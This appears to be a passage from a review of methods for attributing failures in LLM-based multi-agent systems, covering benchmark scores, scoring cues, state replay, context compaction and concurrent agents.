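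In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also trace errors through a graph, and separately look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. They report results for both parts of Who&When, one with 58 runs from a hand-designed team of agents and the other with 126 from automatically generated teams.

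| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the original Who&When paper | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

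Better language models account for part of the improvement since the original paper, but the method matters too. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model the whole log and asked it directly for the decisive step, it was right only 17.9% of the time.

Accuracy falls sharply as runs get longer. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 45.8% of the time on Who&When runs of 11 to 32 steps, and 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The lower figure is still far better than picking a step at random.

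Getting close to the right step is easier than identifying it exactly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines a looser score that accepts any answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. With three steps allowed either way, Deng and colleagues' method scored 71.7%, while the single direct question scored 68.5%. The extra analysis mostly helps to pick the exact step, since a simple question can find the approximate location. In a short log, though, three steps either way may cover most of the run.

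### Reasons to discount the scores

Methods score much higher on Who&When Pro, but its failures are artificial. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This is much better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion. But an inserted error may look out of place, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds cues in the collection that can reveal the faulty step. A method could score well by detecting these cues without identifying why the run failed.

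A step's position can be another cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the Who&When runs from generated teams. Six of the ten published results it checks clearly beat the best rule that ignores the content of the log. One of the six is RAFFLES, which scored 51.6% on the generated teams, slightly more than Liao and colleagues' method.

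*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) shows the importance of position most clearly. This system, unrelated to AgentTrails, builds a graph from the log without a language model. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to the agents that received them, and data to the steps that used it. It then works backwards from the visible error to collect the earlier steps and ranks them by a weighted score. On 550 artificial failures, it ranked the true cause first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4.

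Features describing a step's position make up 70% of that score, and on their own they find the cause 87.3% of the time. Wang had placed 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3. Wang argues that early decisions also have more influence in deployed systems, which is plausible, but this test can't show it because Wang chose where the errors went. The runs also had only 8 to 15 actions and a single cause each. Of the links, 61% record only that one action by an agent followed another. In a long run, working backwards along such links would reach almost everything the agent had done, so the graph would rule out few possible causes.

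Even the expert labels are uncertain. In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators judged which correction would have saved the run, but they didn't test it by making the correction and continuing the run. They also saw suggestions from three language models before deciding. A method that agrees with these labels could therefore still be wrong.

Some failures can plausibly be traced to more than one step, as in 12 of the 28 cases that Wang's system got wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several people's annotations and allows more than one step to have contributed.

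Another limit, according to *CatchBench* (2026), is that these evaluations start with a run that has already failed. A shop with 10,000 refund runs doesn't know which ones went wrong, and the accuracy scores don't include the false alarms it would get from searching all of them. The failure predictors trained on state-machine maps address that problem but don't locate the cause of a failure.

### Replaying the run from a changed step

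The shop could directly test whether step 4 meets the definition of a decisive step. It would restore everything as it was at that step, give the agent the correct order number, and let it continue. Liao and colleagues only ask a language model to predict the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed should rest on continuations that someone has run, or on a method validated against them.

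Papers on agent failure still rarely restore a working state from the middle of a run and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 such papers. One coder found a single paper that did this, and the other found three.

The restored state also has to be right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They continued the run from each state with a fixed program instead of a language model, then restored the state and continued again. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and for 20 of them when it was 20%.

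The restored runs did not all match the originals at first, because the saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 restored runs matched. Comparing the restored runs only with one another would have missed the problem, since the saved copies were byte-for-byte identical and runs restored from the same copy always agreed. Checking only the final grade would also have missed it, because the differences never changed the grade.

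Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the language model, so the shop would have to repeat each version many times, as with the edited refund cases. Testing every step this way, with ten continuations from each, takes about 50,000 further steps for a 100-step run and about 5 million for a 1,000-step run.

A log-based method could reduce the number of steps that need replaying by choosing which ones to replay. Liao and colleagues' method narrows each run down to at most four suspect steps. In Deng and colleagues' method, the steps considered in the last stage included the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, but the method picked that step in only 52.7%. Replaying the suspect steps might identify the right one in many of the runs where the method missed it.

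Editing the agent's history does not undo any effects its mistake has already had on the world. Suppose the agent paid the wrong customer at step 9, and the shop edits the log at step 20 to remove the mistake. The money is still gone, and the agent's history now contradicts the shop's accounts. This test can show how the agent reacts to reading about its mistake, but to measure the mistake's full effect, the shop has to restart the run from before step 9.

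### When the log no longer fits

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Deng and colleagues therefore divide a long log into segments, and the model reads one segment in full with summaries of the others. Without this division, accuracy for the exact step fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. But the summaries can leave out the detail that mattered, such as one wrong digit in an order number.

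The agent being explained has the same limit. Many systems replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Suppose the agent looks up Dana's order at step 20, a summary at step 60 reduces the result to "order eligible", and the agent issues a refund at step 80. The log still contains the delivery date, so a path might include "arrived 12 days ago → refund". But the agent could no longer see the date when it issued the refund. If the summary had wrongly described a 45-day-old order as eligible, the same agent might well have refunded that too. An accurate path therefore requires a record of the text the model could see at each step, as well as the events.

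Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study that tests the effect of these summaries. At 590 points where compaction took place, the researchers rebuilt the situation by repeating the recorded actions, but they did not check that the result matched the original. They then let the agent continue from each point several times with the new summary and several times with a less compressed history.

### More kinds of step, and tasks that change

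Long projects also make it harder to build maps that combine many runs, because they usually involve more tools and more kinds of result, and so need more labels. With 42 labels, the largest number in the twelve datasets that Cho and colleagues studied, there are 1,764 possible arrows from one label to another, and with 200 labels there are 40,000. A map whose states record the last three steps instead of one could need 74,088 states even with 42 labels. Most of these combinations never occur, but each one that does occur appears less often, so a team needs more runs to estimate how often the agent takes each arrow.

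Long runs also tend to be few. A three-day project may produce thousands of steps but only one example of how the agent finishes such a project. Broader labels would give more examples of each labeled step, but they also hide more detail, as the single "lookup" label did.

Tasks can also change during a run. Dana might ask for a refund, decide on an exchange instead, and then report that her address is wrong. A method that takes its requirements from her first message would judge the later steps by the wrong goal. Liao and colleagues' method divides a run into subtasks, which helps if the divisions come in the right places. This remedy isn't available to a surrogate trained only on refunds, because its agreement on refunds doesn't show whether it would agree on exchanges.

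The agent may change between runs. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses of failed spreadsheet tasks to rewrite an agent's instructions. Its accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with instructions from an existing failure-analysis method. The diagnoses were useful even though such methods often miss the exact step. But a map built from the old runs would no longer describe the improved agent.

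### Many agents at once

Liao and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. When several work at the same time, their steps have no single order. One agent may post a message that a second reads an hour later and a third never reads. A decision path then has to record what each agent had read when it acted, which a list of events sorted by time doesn't show. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five agents to 719,400 among 1,200.

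With several agents, there may be no decisive step. Suppose two agents check every large refund, and the shop pays if either approves. Both wrongly approve a refund for a $900 sofa. Correcting either agent alone would not prevent the payment, because the other's approval is enough, so neither approval is decisive. If the shop requires both approvals, correcting either agent would prevent the payment, and the decisive step is by definition whichever approval came first. The agents make the same mistakes in both cases, and an explanation that names only one mistake would miss the other.

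METR reconstructed the main sequence of events and many of the reasons the agents wrote down, using the messages and transcripts of about 1,200 agents. But it relied heavily on AI analysts that were often unreliable, and it could not rule out errors it had missed.
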